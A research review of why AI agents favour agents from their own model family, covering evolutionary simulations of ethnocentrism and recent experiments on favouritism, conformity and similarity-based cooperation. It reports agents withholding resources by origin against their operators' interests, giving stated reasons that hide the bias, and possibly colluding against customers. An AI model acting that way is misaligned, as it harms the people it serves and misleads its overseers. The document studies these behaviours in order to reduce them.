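# Reducing favouritism by origin among AI agents from different developers

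## Why does favouring one's own group arise, and where could a designer intervene?

An AI agent is a software system, usually a large language model with access to tools, that acts for a person or an organisation over several steps. Companies use agents to trade, negotiate and review work, and these agents increasingly deal with agents from other companies. Researchers have begun to find that some agents treat a counterpart better or worse depending on which model the counterpart runs on. People show a similar bias towards their own group, even when they have been assigned to it at random, and evolutionary theorists have long used computer simulations to study how such a bias could spread through a population. Their work offers an explanation of why favouritism arises and suggests where a designer could intervene.

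Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, use the example of a lender's agent that negotiates loans with customers' agents. Three customers might have the same income, debts and repayment record, but use agents that run on different models: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. If the lender's agent offers more credit to the Claude agent, the other two customers are offered less because of a choice of software that has no bearing on whether they will repay. Cassel and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, raise this as a risk and did not test a lender. They did find, averaging over seven other settings, that Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for partners from their own model family.

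An agent's origin here means the model family it runs on and the developer that made it. These usually go together, but a bank can build its agent on another company's model, in which case favouring the model family is different from favouring the bank. Origin-based favouritism means treating another agent better or worse because of its origin when neither its conduct nor the task gives a reason to.

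Sometimes there is a good reason to treat agents differently by origin. Suppose security researchers had shown that agents of one family obey instructions that a stranger hides in a document. A lender's agent would then be justified in asking those agents for extra proof of identity. Two agents on the same model may also misread a contract clause in the same way, so an agent that wants a second opinion on the clause does well to choose a partner from a different family. Cassel and colleagues grant that a model may reasonably trust its own family more where the two reason alike. An agent from the same family is thus easier to predict but less useful as an independent check, and which of these matters depends on the task.

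In the loan case, none of this justifies changing the size of the loan. A family's record of forging documents would justify checking documents more closely, but not charging a higher interest rate to a customer whose documents passed those checks.

### Helping, refusing and tags

Evolutionary theorists approach favouritism through the older question of why anyone helps a stranger at all. They usually state it as a donation game, in which one player can give up *c* to provide another with a larger benefit *b*. For example, an agent that forwards a file it has already cleaned spends a second and may save its partner an hour. When two players each face this choice, both gain *b* − *c* if both help and nothing if both refuse. If only one helps, the helper loses *c* and the other gains *b*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each player does better by *c* if it refuses, whatever its partner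 does, but both do worse if both refuse than if both help.

Helping can be the better choice only if helpers receive more help than refusers do. Suppose a partner helps a player who helps with probability *p* and a player who refuses with probability *q*, where *b* is the benefit of being helped and *c* is the cost of helping. Helping then earns *pb* − *c* on average and refusing earns *qb*, so helping is better when (*p* − *q*)*b* > *c*. If the benefit is three times the cost, *p* must exceed *q* by more than one third. The simulated players in *Outgroup Homogeneity Bias Causes Ingroup Favoritism* (Montrey and Shultz, 2019) use this condition to decide whether to help.

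A player who remembers past partners can create that gap by helping only those who helped before. Another way is to use tags, which are visible markers of group membership that are not in themselves tied to any particular behaviour (Hales and Edmonds, 2018, *Intragenerational Cultural Evolution and Ethnocentrism*). If most players who share a tag happen to be helpers, a player who helps only its own tag will tend to help those who help back.

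### Hammond and Axelrod's model

*The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), by Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod, presents the standard model of how this happens. The model starts with an empty grid of 50 by 50 cells whose edges wrap around, so that every cell has four neighbours. Each agent occupies one cell and never moves. It has one of four colours, which serves as its tag, and separate rules for whether to help neighbours of its own colour and neighbours of a different colour. This gives four strategies. An ethnocentric agent helps only its own colour, a universal cooperator helps everyone, a selfish agent helps no one, and a "traitorous" agent helps only other colours. Colour and strategy are separate traits, so an agent of any colour can have any strategy.

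A run consists of 2,000 cycles, and each cycle has four steps:

1. A newcomer with random traits appears in a random empty cell.
2. Every agent starts with a 12 per cent chance of reproducing and plays the donation game once with each neighbour. Giving help takes 1 percentage point off that chance, and receiving help adds 3.
3. The agents take turns in random order. Each one, with the probability it has accumulated, places a copy of itself in an empty neighbouring cell, if there is one. Each trait of the copy has a 0.5 per cent chance of mutating.
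4. Every agent dies with a probability of 10 per cent, which frees cells for the next cycle.

Agents in Hammond and Axelrod's model have no memory and cannot learn. If their traits were simply random, a quarter of them would follow each of the four strategies. Over the last 100 cycles of the runs, about 75 per cent of agents were ethnocentric, 15 per cent were universal cooperators, 8 per cent were selfish and 2 per cent were traitorous. Lima, Hadzibeganovic and Stauffer (2009) repeated the simulation on a grid of about a million cells in *Evolution of ethnocentrism on undirected and directed Barabási-Albert networks* and found that 77 per cent of agents were ethnocentric.

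Copies appear next to their parents, so agents of the same colour and strategy form clusters. Deep inside a cluster of helpers, an agent gains 3 percentage points and loses 1 with each of its four neighbours, so its chance of reproducing rises from 12 to 20 per cent. Universal cooperators and ethnocentric agents do equally well there. De, Gelfand and colleagues (2015) reran the model in *The Inevitability of Ethnocentrism Revisited* and found that universal cooperators were briefly abundant at the start.

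Ethnocentric agents gain an advantage once the grid fills and clusters meet. Suppose an agent at a border has two neighbours of its own colour and two of another. If it is a universal cooperator and the other colour is ethnocentric, it gains 4 points from its own group and loses 2 by helping the other, which leaves it with a 14 per cent chance of reproducing. An ethnocentric agent on the other side, facing two universal cooperators, gains 4 points from its own group and another 6 from the cooperators without helping them, which raises its chance to 22 per cent. It is therefore more likely to fill the next empty cell, which moves the border in its group's favour. Mouri and Shultz (2015), in *Cooperative Intergroup Mating Can Overcome Ethnocentrism in Diverse Populations*, describe the same mechanism, in which ethnocentric agents win by refusing help to the generous members of other groups.

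Selfish agents fail for a different reason. One selfish agent among four helpers has a 24 per cent chance of reproducing, the highest possible, but its copies settle around it and do not help one another, so the chance falls back to 12 per cent within a selfish cluster. Without the ethnocentric strategy in the model, universal cooperators dominate the grid, far ahead of selfish agents, so free-riders do not defeat universal cooperation here.

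The population is also worse off when the ethnocentric strategy wins. Where two ethnocentric clusters meet, their members refuse to cooperate with each other, so a border agent of the kind described above stays at 16 per cent instead of the 20 per cent it would reach between two clusters of universal cooperators.

Hammond and Axelrod halved and doubled the main parameters, including the cost of helping, the number of colours and the size of the grid, and the final shares changed little. They also concluded that favouritism sustains cooperation. In Lima and colleagues' account of the paper, the ability to tell groups apart lets cooperation survive even when the cost of helping is high, because helpers then have to hold off free-riders of their own colour, and favouritism appears to be necessary when that cost is highest. *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, a later article in the *Journal of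 Conflict Resolution*, disputes this. In its simulations, cooperation is higher when groups are removed from the model entirely.

The disagreement matters for any plan to hide agents' origins. If favouritism sustains helping, agents that cannot see one another's origin might treat everyone equally by helping no one. The border arithmetic suggests that this danger is small when helpers give up little, since clusters of universal cooperators thrive without labels. The models don't settle how large the danger is when helpers give up a lot. An experiment that hides origin should therefore record how much agents help in total as well as how evenly they help.

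The result also depends on where agents interact and reproduce. Hales and Edmonds report that later researchers found two conditions necessary for favouritism in this model: agents must play with their neighbours and place their offspring nearby. Lima and colleagues replaced the grid with a network in which a few nodes have very many links. With two-way links, 71 per cent of agents still ended up ethnocentric, and universal cooperators almost disappeared. With one-way links, about 25 per cent of agents used each of the four strategies, as would be expected if traits were random.

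### Five points of intervention

Hammond and Axelrod's agents favour their own colour in a simulation where they can see one another's colour and meet mainly their own kin. They have no memory, receive no information from others, and face no punishment for refusing to help. The designer of an agent system can set each of these conditions differently.

| Point of intervention | In Hammond and Axelrod's model | Design choice for AI agents |
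|---|---|---|
| What an agent can see | A colour that every neighbour can read | Hide the agent's origin |
| What it remembers | Nothing | Give each agent a persistent identifier, so that others can recall how that one behaved |
| Who shares that memory | No one | A reputation registry open to agents from all developers |
| Who penalises | No one | A neutral enforcement body |
| How easily groups meet | Four fixed neighbours, mostly kin | Interoperability standards |

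Agents cannot follow the ethnocentric rule if they cannot see each other's colour, but they may find a substitute. Hales and Edmonds gave their simulated agents a fixed "ethnic" marker and a "cultural" tag that could change, and let each agent define its own group by either one, by both or by neither. Agents usually came to define their groups by the changeable tag, which supported cooperation between agents with different ethnic markers. In some circumstances, however, they came to combine the two markers, and bouts of ethnocentrism followed. An AI agent whose developer's name is hidden may still have a recognisable writing style, which other agents could use in place of the name.

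Favouritism can arise from how agents remember bad experiences. Montrey and Shultz simulated 1,000 players, each with ten partners, in two groups with arbitrary tags. The players had no inherited strategy. They estimated *p* and *q* from past games and applied the rule given earlier. When each player kept a separate record for every partner, cooperation settled at about 84 per cent, and group membership made no difference. When players kept individual records for their own group but a single joint record for the other, cooperation across the groups broke down. One outsider's refusal lowered a player's opinion of all outsiders, so the player retaliated against innocent ones, who retaliated in turn. The problem was milder with more groups. With only two, even cutting each player down to three partners did not help. A market with a handful of large model families would have few groups, so the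 problem would be close to its worst.

A persistent identifier, meaning a name or key that stays with one agent over time, lets others blame the agent that misbehaved without having to reveal its origin. De and colleagues, in their 2015 extension of Hammond and Axelrod's model, let some agents respond to a partner's colour and others to the individual partner's last move. When no agents moved, those that went by colour made up 75 per cent of the population. Once more than 2 per cent of agents moved to a new place in each cycle, about 80 per cent went by the partner's last move, and most of these copied it. Some language models can also judge individuals separately from their group. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, found that when a candidate's own record conflicted with its group's reputation, the stronger models she tested went by the record, while the smallest went by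 the group.

An agent remembers only partners it has already met, and a lender's agent will mostly face strangers. A reputation registry could fill this gap with a shared record of conduct that agents from different developers can read and write. It relies on indirect reciprocity, the practice of helping those known to have helped others. Earlier models suggest that reputations have to circulate across groups, since favouritism can return when they circulate only within a group.

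Punishment discourages refusal to cooperate, but whoever inflicts it also loses something. De, Nau and Gelfand (2017), in *Using Game Theory to Study the Evolution of Cultural Norms*, describe simulations in which an uninvolved third party could give up 1 unit to take 3 from a player who had refused to cooperate. Agents could see which of their neighbours punished. Punishment by third parties spread only where individuals dealt repeatedly with the same few others and rarely moved away. A punisher there recovers its losses, because the neighbours it deters go on to cooperate with it.

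In these two sets of simulations, movement weakens favouritism but also removes the incentive to police others. Agents that meet new counterparts from all over the internet resemble the mobile population, so their designers probably cannot count on volunteers to punish misconduct. This is a reason to create a neutral enforcement body, an organisation or mechanism that no single developer controls and that can judge conduct and impose penalties. Such a body has to know whom to penalise. Hiding an agent's origin from everyone would remove the label that triggers favouritism, but it would also remove the means of holding the developer accountable.

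Interoperability standards are common technical protocols that let agents from different developers find and talk to each other. Their role is roughly that of movement on the grid, but contact between groups may not be enough. Mouri and Shultz replaced copying with mating, in which a pair could produce offspring only if at least one partner was willing to cooperate with the other. Universal cooperation then dominated as long as helping cost less than about 0.4 of the benefit. When they let agents mate at random with any neighbour, or forbade mating across groups, universal cooperation no longer dominated at any cost-to-benefit ratio. Its success depended on agents needing the cooperation of outsiders. For AI agents, this would mean tasks that neither side can finish alone. A shared protocol makes such tasks possible but does not by itself create them.

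### How far the comparison holds

De and colleagues warn in the 2017 paper that models of this kind leave out most of what shapes real behaviour and cannot give exact numerical predictions. The models can still show how one condition leads to another. The 2 per cent threshold for movement and the 0.4 ratio of cost to benefit therefore cannot be applied directly to a loan market, but the direction of each effect may be the same there.

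Deployed agents do not have offspring in the next cell, so something else would have to drive selection among them. Models of human culture replace birth with imitation. In the usual rule, individual *i* compares its payoff π*ᵢ* with the payoff π*ⱼ* of a random neighbour *j*, and adopts *j*'s strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(*s*(π*ᵢ* − π*ⱼ*))), where *s* sets how much payoffs matter. This probability is one half when the payoffs are equal and close to one when the neighbour's is far higher.

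Several processes around AI agents could work this way. A firm whose agent strikes poor deals may move to the model family that a competitor uses. Operators copy prompts from agents that do well, and these written instructions steer how an agent behaves. A developer that trains its next model on records of successful negotiations would pass on the habits in those records, including any favouritism. Data would be needed to show how strongly each process operates and whether it encourages or discourages favouritism. For example, a lender whose agent turns away good borrowers because of their software loses money, which discourages favouritism.

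Hales and Edmonds's model is closer to this situation than Hammond and Axelrod's. Its agents do not reproduce or die. Each keeps a fixed marker, much as an AI agent keeps its model family until someone replaces the model, and copies everything else from agents with higher payoffs. Hales and Edmonds call copying all these other traits together a critical assumption, because cooperation would be unlikely to evolve among agents that could pick out only the traits that benefit themselves. The assumption holds when an operator copies a competitor's prompt unchanged, but not when an engineer edits it line by line.

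A borrower who learns that lenders' agents favour Claude can switch to Claude, whereas an agent in Hammond and Axelrod's model cannot change its colour to please a neighbour. Such switching would increase Claude's market share even if no agent changed its behaviour.

Other parts of the grid model have no counterpart in deployed systems. Colour and strategy vary independently on the grid, but thousands of deployed agents share one underlying model, so their origin carries some information about how they will act. This makes favouritism harder to distinguish from warranted reliance than it is on the grid. An agent on the grid also keeps what it earns, while the gains of a lender's agent go to the lender. And a developer can retrain a model and change every copy of it at once, which no one can do to an evolving population.

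Favouritism may arise without selection. Montrey and Shultz's players came to favour their own group through learning alone. Chen put language-model agents into two arbitrarily named groups for a single session of ten rounds of a point-sharing game, and most of the models she tested came to favour their own group, largely by copying what they had seen it do. It is unclear why models are disposed to behave this way. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a study of how far models go along with the majority view of AI and human peers, found the strongest in-group favouritism when the peers were fellow AIs. The study could not determine whether this tendency arises despite training, because of it or independently of it. Telling these explanations apart, it adds, would require developers to disclose how they train their models to weigh other agents.

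## Do AI agents favour agents of their own origin, and what triggers it?

Some AI agents treat agents of their own model family better than others. The size of the difference varies with the model and the task, and in one experiment the other agent's name alone was enough to produce it. The most direct evidence comes from Cassel and colleagues, who paired five models with one another: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. In each session, one agent (the responder) could help or protect another (the recipient) and could read which model the recipient ran on.

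The researchers wanted to measure "welfare regard", a disposition to consider how one's actions affect another agent for that agent's own sake. They could observe only whether the responder acted as if it had this disposition, since an agent may share a machine just because sharing looks efficient. The motive matters less for the question of favouritism than whether the responder acts differently when only the recipient's origin changes.

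### Five models in seven settings

Four of the seven settings concern care or protection. In one, the responder hands part of its work to a subagent and then sees a reviewer insult the subagent. In the others, it reads that a peer is stuck on a mathematical proof, designs an experiment that might distress the model under study, or monitors a conversation in which one agent abuses another. The researchers counted how often the responder stepped in, for example by comforting the peer or giving the experimental subject a way to quit.

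In the other three settings, the responder holds something both agents need for their work, which is closer to how agents deal with each other in business. In one, two agents run software tests on shared machines. The responder has 48,000 units of computing capacity, exactly enough for its six batches at 8,000 units each. The recipient has no capacity and needs 12,000 units to run its twelve batches at 1,000 units each. Giving it all 12,000 would leave the responder short by one and a half batches, and the recipient has nothing to give in return.

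Averaged over the settings, a responder's rate of helping its own family differed from its rate of helping other families by up to 13 percentage points. Claude helped in 48 per cent of cases when the recipient was another Claude model and in 36 per cent when it was not. This gap appeared in five of the seven settings, although the monitoring result did not replicate. It was close to zero in the other two, where Claude managed a subagent or met a struggling peer. Gemini also favoured its own family, but mainly in those two settings, so a developer that tested it only on sharing computing capacity might conclude that it treats all families alike.

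Grok showed the reverse pattern and treated other Grok agents worse than the rest. In one setting, two agents share a computing cluster for a fixed period. The responder's six jobs, of about 18 minutes each, fill the period, so the recipient can run its six three-minute jobs only if the responder gives up some of its own. Grok gave up about half of its jobs for GPT and Gemini recipients but under 4 per cent for Grok recipients. However, Grok recipients asked for help in only 23 per cent of sessions, while recipients running other models asked in at least 86 per cent. Claude, GPT and Kimi also gave Grok less than they gave anyone else. An agent that does not ask is likely to receive less whatever its name, so this part of the pattern looks more like a response to conduct than to origin.

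Family effects in the cluster setting were otherwise weak. Claude gave up 22.5 per cent of its jobs for another Claude agent and 17.7 per cent for agents from other families, and GPT showed a similar gap. Gemini and Kimi gave up four to five percentage points less for their own families than for others. Each pair of models had at most 20 sessions, and none of these differences would be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The case for favouritism in Claude depends on the pattern across settings, because this setting alone would not establish it.

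The operator's instructions also affect favouritism. In one version of the software-testing setting, Cassel's team told Claude that deciding how to allocate capacity among the agents was part of its role, and Claude gave about as much as the setting allowed to both an Opus 4.8 and a GPT-5.5 recipient. In another version, they made Claude responsible only for its own service, and it gave almost nothing to either. The gap between the two recipients was widest when the instructions specified little about Claude's role and so left the decision open, as they usually do in cases the operator did not foresee.

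### The name and the model behind it

An agent that helps Claude agents more might be reacting to their name or to the way they write and bargain. Cassel and colleagues separated the two in a procurement setting where Claude Opus 4.8 decides whether to share resources with a coworker. They independently varied the coworker's underlying model and the name Claude saw. Claude shared resources in 51 per cent of cases when the coworker was GPT-5.5 under the name Opus 4.8, and in 15 per cent when it was Opus 4.8 under the name GPT-5.5. The name had a statistically significant effect and the underlying model did not, even though GPT coworkers behaved differently and made fewer requests.

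For this responder in this setting, the recipient's actual behaviour was therefore not the main cause. Claude's own ratings also do not support the explanation that it treated the name as a sign of ability and sent resources to the model it thought would use them best, because it rated the capability of both models at about 75 out of 100.

Claude's stated reasons changed with the peer's name. When it shared resources with a peer labelled as Claude, it justified this as maximising efficiency in 76 per cent of sessions. When the peer had another model's name, Claude said in 87 per cent of sessions that it kept the resources to focus on its own task. Either reason would look acceptable to an auditor who read one session at a time, so the pattern shows only when sessions are compared.

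Cassel's team also had a model read 510 sessions in which a Claude responder dealt with a Claude recipient. In about 10 per cent Claude acknowledged that the recipient's identity influenced it, in about 3 per cent it denied this, and in 71 per cent it did not mention identity. Claude acknowledged the influence more often where resources were at stake, in 25 per cent of sessions in the procurement setting and 35 per cent in the software-testing setting. In one session on the shared cluster, Claude reasoned: "We're both the same model doing legitimate independent work. Cooperating is the right call." The researchers saw only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may leave out some mentions.

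A model's name can suggest its size as well as its family. When the team asked Claude to design potentially distressing experiments on 66 open models, it voiced more concern about the larger ones (a rank correlation of 0.86), although the only sizes in the request were those in some of the names. Changing a name therefore changes several beliefs at once, and the procurement experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

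Favouring a model family also differs from favouring the company behind it. Cassel and colleagues report that *Value Leakage*, a 2026 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues, found similar effects of labels, which models often didn't mention in their explanations, and also found that Claude models favoured Anthropic, their developer. If a bank builds its agent on Claude, a bias towards the Claude family would help the bank. A bias towards Anthropic would appear when a Claude agent compares suppliers that include Anthropic. Hiding which model the bank uses would address only the bias towards the family.

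### Believing one's own family

Favouritism can also affect whom an agent believes. *LLMs Trust Their Own* tested 12 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on questions with a single correct answer, from comparing the lengths of lines to logic puzzles. Before answering, each model read the replies of seven supposed peers, who all gave the same wrong answer. In one version, the prompt named the model's own family and labelled the peers either as members of it or as GPT models. The study measured conformity, which is how often a model switched from the answer it had reached alone to the peers' wrong one.

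Without any labels, the models conformed 13.3 per cent of the time. They conformed 16.4 per cent of the time when the peers belonged to their own family, a rise that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086), and 6.9 per cent of the time when the peers were GPT models, a significant fall. The evidence is therefore clearer that models discounted outsiders than that they favoured their own family. Ten of the 12 models did conform more to their own family, but Llama 3.2 3B pulled down the average because it conformed 40.8 per cent of the time without labels and less under every label. Without it, the rise is 4.4 points and significant, but that result deserves less weight because the model was excluded after its results were seen.

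The other family was always GPT, so the fall could reflect something the models had learned about GPT in particular. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because, in the same study, arbitrary colour labels had at least as much influence as the names of real model families. When the prompt instead assigned the model to "Group Blue" and labelled the peers Blue or Green, conformity was 16.4 per cent with peers of its own colour and 4.2 per cent with peers of the other.

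The labels also changed the effect of a lone dissenter who gave the correct answer. In a classic experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, one such ally cut people's conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. Averaged over the kinds of group, however, the models followed a wrong majority from their own group 16.7 per cent of the time when nobody dissented, and 21.4 per cent when the dissenter came from the other group. A correct dissenter from their own group made no real difference. So if several Llama agents on a review panel made an error and a GPT agent rightly objected, the objection might push another Llama agent towards the error.

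When the prompt asked the models to reason step by step before answering, conformity without labels fell to 6.7 per cent. It averaged 8.1 per cent when the majority was from the model's own group and 5.6 per cent when it was from the other group, and neither figure differed significantly from the unlabelled one. A small effect remained only for the colour groups. However, reasoning does not always prevent favouritism. In the software-testing setting, Cassel's team ran Claude at a very high reasoning effort, and it still gave more to its own family. A logic puzzle has an answer that careful reasoning can find, but a decision about sharing capacity leaves room for reasons that justify the model's preference.

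The same study also tested a claim about credibility in place of group names. Labelling peers "safety-aligned" raised conformity to the wrong answer to 19.6 per cent, and labelling them as lacking that status lowered it to 6.2 per cent. Models still followed a majority that shared their own status more than one that did not, so the credential also acted as a group label.

Agents can also show this kind of bias towards peers with similar personas, a similarity unrelated to who built the model. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents written personas and showed them conflicting opinions from one peer with a similar persona and one with a dissimilar persona. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, all older models, accepted the same wrong answer more often from the similar peer, and the preference grew as the personas became more different.

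### Groups with meaningless names

Models learn associations with real model names in training, so experiments use invented groups to test group membership without those associations. In *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, Lee (2026) divided 20 agents into two groups called Kappa and Tilon and let them interact for 500 turns. At each turn, one agent met a random partner and chose one of six actions, such as cooperating, paying a compliment, criticising or spreading gossip. Each action changed a trust score between 0 and 1 by a fixed amount, and the agents saw their trust scores before choosing. Lee ran the simulation separately on six open-weight models, so the two groups in a run never came from different model families.

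While the labels stayed hidden, agents trusted both groups equally. Once they could see the labels, all six models acted more friendly toward their own group. By the end they also trusted it more, by between 0.014 (OLMo 2) and 0.100 (Qwen3), and the gap was still growing. The agents did not become more hostile overall. Llama 3.1, for instance, complimented its own group about 12 percentage points more often and gave outsiders more neutral responses instead. A log of the agents' actions that left out the recipients would not have shown the bias.

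The final trust gaps depend partly on Lee's rules. Compliments and cooperation raised trust on both sides, and the agents saw the higher scores before their next choice, so a small initial preference could grow. The gaps show how a preference might accumulate, but they don't predict its size in a market. Lee also tried limiting each agent to two high-value actions in every ten turns, on the theory that scarcity makes groups more hostile. Bias instead fell in every model, though only slightly in two of them.

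Chen found that cost has a much stronger effect than this, and that it separates two causes that Lee's design combines, the label and the history that becomes attached to it. In each round of her point-sharing game, every agent divided points between a member of its own arbitrarily named group and a member of the other, and kept a log of who had given what to whom. She then tested each agent on single decisions and measured favouritism as the points it gave its own group's candidate minus those it gave the other group's. The tests covered fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models.

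When the agent had to give away all ten points, a label with no history behind it produced large effects, such as 6.2 points on GPT-4.1 mini and 9.6 on GPT-5.6 Terra. When the agent could keep points for itself, the median effect on the twelve models with a substantial label effect fell from about 6 points to about 2. Chen traced part of the original effect to a sentence telling the agent it would receive nothing either way. Deleting that sentence cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from more than half to a quarter.

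This result suggests that the conformity experiments, in which the model lost nothing by accepting a peer's answer, may overstate how much labels matter when an agent has something to lose. But agents also make many real decisions in which they have nothing to lose, such as when a reviewing agent accepts one contractor's work over another's. Chen's task in which the agent gives up nothing may be the better guide to those decisions, while the one that requires a sacrifice may be more useful for understanding bargaining.

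When giving left agents with less for themselves, past play affected favouritism more than group labels did. Ten rounds of play added between about 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and the effect extended to strangers who carried a group's label but had never played. To find out what agents were learning, Chen replaced the real log of play with scripted ones. Agents favoured their own group after reading a log in which groups favoured their own members. When the log showed everyone splitting evenly, favouritism fell to between 0 and 1.6 points, and when it showed the agent's own group favouring the other side, the agent did the same. This held on all 15 OpenAI models, which is good evidence that they had no fixed preference for their own side.

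Chen found that stronger models put an individual's record above the group. In the logs the models saw, the groups favoured themselves, but the candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy towards it and the outsider had been generous. With group labels hidden, 11 models gave more to the outsider, and only the four smallest gave more to the insider. Showing the labels moved some mid-sized models back towards their group. In a separate test, a member of the agent's own group cheated. Almost every model then gave the cheater nothing but barely changed how it treated the rest of the group, whereas Montrey and Shultz's simulated players blamed all outsiders for one refusal.

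GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, the newest models Chen tested, split points evenly when they played live, Astra in 590 of 592 replies. But after reading scripted logs of groups that favoured themselves, Astra favoured its own group by 5.6 points and Sonnet 5.5 by 5.7, while Opus 5.5 did so by only 0.8. Astra had stayed even-handed in live play because its peers were even-handed from the first round, so it saw no bias to copy. In a market it would also meet agents on other models, some of which favour their own side, and it might copy them.

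Chen's groups were arbitrary colours, not model families, and favouritism between real families could be stronger or weaker. A colour gives a model no reason to expect anything of the group's members, whereas the name "Opus 4.8" may suggest competence, shared values or a common developer. This may be why a name alone changed how much Claude gave by 36 percentage points in the procurement setting, where sharing required a sacrifice and the agents had no history. Chen also found that the wording of her prompts could change the results by about two points, and that plainer wording removed the history effect from some smaller models. A direct test would combine the newest models, real family names, a choice that requires a sacrifice and a log that the experimenter controls, which none of these studies does.

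### Reasoning alike

An agent might also cooperate with its own family because it expects the other agent to reach the same decision. The usual argument for refusing in the donation game is that an agent does better by refusing, whatever its partner does. But if both agents run on the same model with the same instructions, the reasoning that leads one to refuse will probably lead the other to refuse too. The choice is then effectively between both helping and both refusing, and both do better if they help.

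This argument is controversial because it treats an agent's own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose, an approach called evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory holds that an agent should consider only what its choice causes. Since helping does not cause the partner to help, a causal reasoner refuses to help even an exact copy of itself.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) turns the evidential argument into an equilibrium condition. If one agent changes its strategy, the other makes the same change with probability *s* and otherwise keeps its current strategy. A pair of matching strategies is stable if neither agent expects to gain from changing, given the chance that the other changes too.

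For the donation game, with *b* the benefit of help and *c* its cost, the condition takes a few lines to work out:

1. If both agents help, each earns *b* − *c*.
2. Suppose one considers refusing. With probability *s* the partner also refuses and both earn nothing. With probability 1 − *s* the partner still helps, and the refuser earns *b*. Its expected payoff is (1 − *s*)*b*.
3. Helping is stable if *b* − *c* ≥ (1 − *s*)*b*, which simplifies to *sb* ≥ *c*, or *s* ≥ *c*/*b*.

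Refusing only some of the time does not change the result, because the payoff varies linearly between always helping and always refusing. The condition is also a case of the earlier rule (*p* − *q*)*b* > *c*. The partner helps a helper with probability *p* = 1 and a refuser with probability *q* = 1 − *s*, so *p* − *q* = *s*. Similarity produces this difference here, as memory of past partners does in other settings.

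With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, mutual help earns each agent 2, and the threshold for *s* is one third. At *s* = 0.5, an agent that refuses expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it does better to help. At *s* = 0.2, it expects 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so it refuses. Mutual refusal is unstable above one third, because an agent that switches to helping expects 3*s* − 1, which is positive.

Kundu and colleagues tested whether models behave this way. They told nine models that the other agent's decision-making was a given percentage similar to theirs, and had them play a one-off game equivalent to a donation game with *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, where the threshold is 50 per cent. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o refused to cooperate almost every time. Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always refused at 0 per cent similarity and always cooperated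 from somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent upwards. With more reasoning effort, Gemini switched sharply at 50 per cent, as the formula predicts. When the team raised the benefit but not the cost, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma started to cooperate at much lower similarity, which the formula also predicts.

Other models did not follow the theory. GPT-5.4 mini refused to cooperate at every level of similarity, including 100 per cent, and reasoned causally when it explained itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 per cent similarity and never at 100 per cent. All the models explained their choices mainly by their own payoffs and rarely by the total for both players, so the cooperation looks more like self-interested calculation than loyalty.

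The source of the similarity score affected the models' choices much less. Gemini and Claude cooperated on high scores even when the prompt said that the score compared sequences of random coin tosses or dice rolls. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated to some extent when the prompt said that a score existed but was unavailable. A number that carries no information can evidently work as a tag, like a colour on Hammond and Axelrod's grid.

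### When cooperation between similar agents is favouritism

An agent can have good reason to help another when evidence shows that the two decide alike, and help given on that evidence is not favouritism. For example, if a Claude agent helps a Gemini agent whose choices in similar games have matched its own 60 per cent of the time, but refuses a Claude agent with different instructions whose choices have matched only 20 per cent of the time, then with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 it has applied the same threshold to both, and origin played no part.

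An agent that knows only the other's name has much weaker evidence. Two agents running on the same model may have opposite goals, and Kundu and colleagues point out that an exact copy would need the same underlying model, surrounding software and instructions. A different name also doesn't show that an agent reasons differently. Kundu and colleagues compared the responses of five models from four developers on sets of test questions and found similarity scores between 62 and 99 per cent, except when they counted matching answers on a very difficult academic exam.

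Taken at face value, those similarity scores give a model little reason to prefer its own family, since every pair is well above the threshold of one third. A model that scored 0.95 with its own family and 0.70 with the others would have grounds to treat them differently only when *c*/*b* lay between those two numbers, which means that the help was worth between about 1.05 and 1.43 times its cost. Most of the gains from cooperation come from exchanges where help is worth far more than that.

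The similarity scores are not a fully reliable guide to cooperation, because models that agree on test questions may not make the same bargaining decision. GPT-5.4 mini refused to cooperate at every level of similarity, so a Gemini agent that relied on a high score with it would help and receive nothing in return. When Kundu's team had the models play using the measured scores, they achieved about 72 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation if the scores came from moral or personality questions, but almost none if they came from the academic exam.

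Shared reasoning could explain part of what Cassel and colleagues observed, since Claude would naturally use the name "Opus 4.8" to judge whether a coworker thinks as it does. It does not easily explain the software-testing results. The recipient there had nothing to give, so the responder could gain nothing by expecting it to make the same choice. Claude might reason that it could have landed in the other role, and that a Claude agent in its present role would then have helped it. But this is a policy of mutual aid among Claude agents, and it leaves the responder's operator with unfinished tests. The operator, or a GPT agent in the same queue, would find it hard to distinguish from favouritism.

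Even well-founded cooperation between two agents can harm other people. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents may collude against users or third parties. For example, if two shops' pricing agents run on the same model, both might keep prices high because each expects the other to reason the same way, and customers would pay more. In the loan example, the similarity between the customer's agent and the lender's agent in how they reason doesn't help predict whether the customer will repay, so it cannot justify a better rate.

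### Which cause each design choice would reach

Hiding an agent's origin should reduce the kind of bias Claude showed in the procurement setting, which depended on the agent's name and not on its underlying model. It will do less where agents know one another individually. Chen's agents kept favouring members of their own group after she hid the group labels, because they remembered who the members were. The favouritism fell to about zero only when she also gave the candidates new names. Persistent identifiers would let agents work out the groups again if their records showed which family each agent belonged to. Hiding origin also removes a rough clue to whether two agents reason alike, although a third party that knew both could report a measured similarity score without naming either family.

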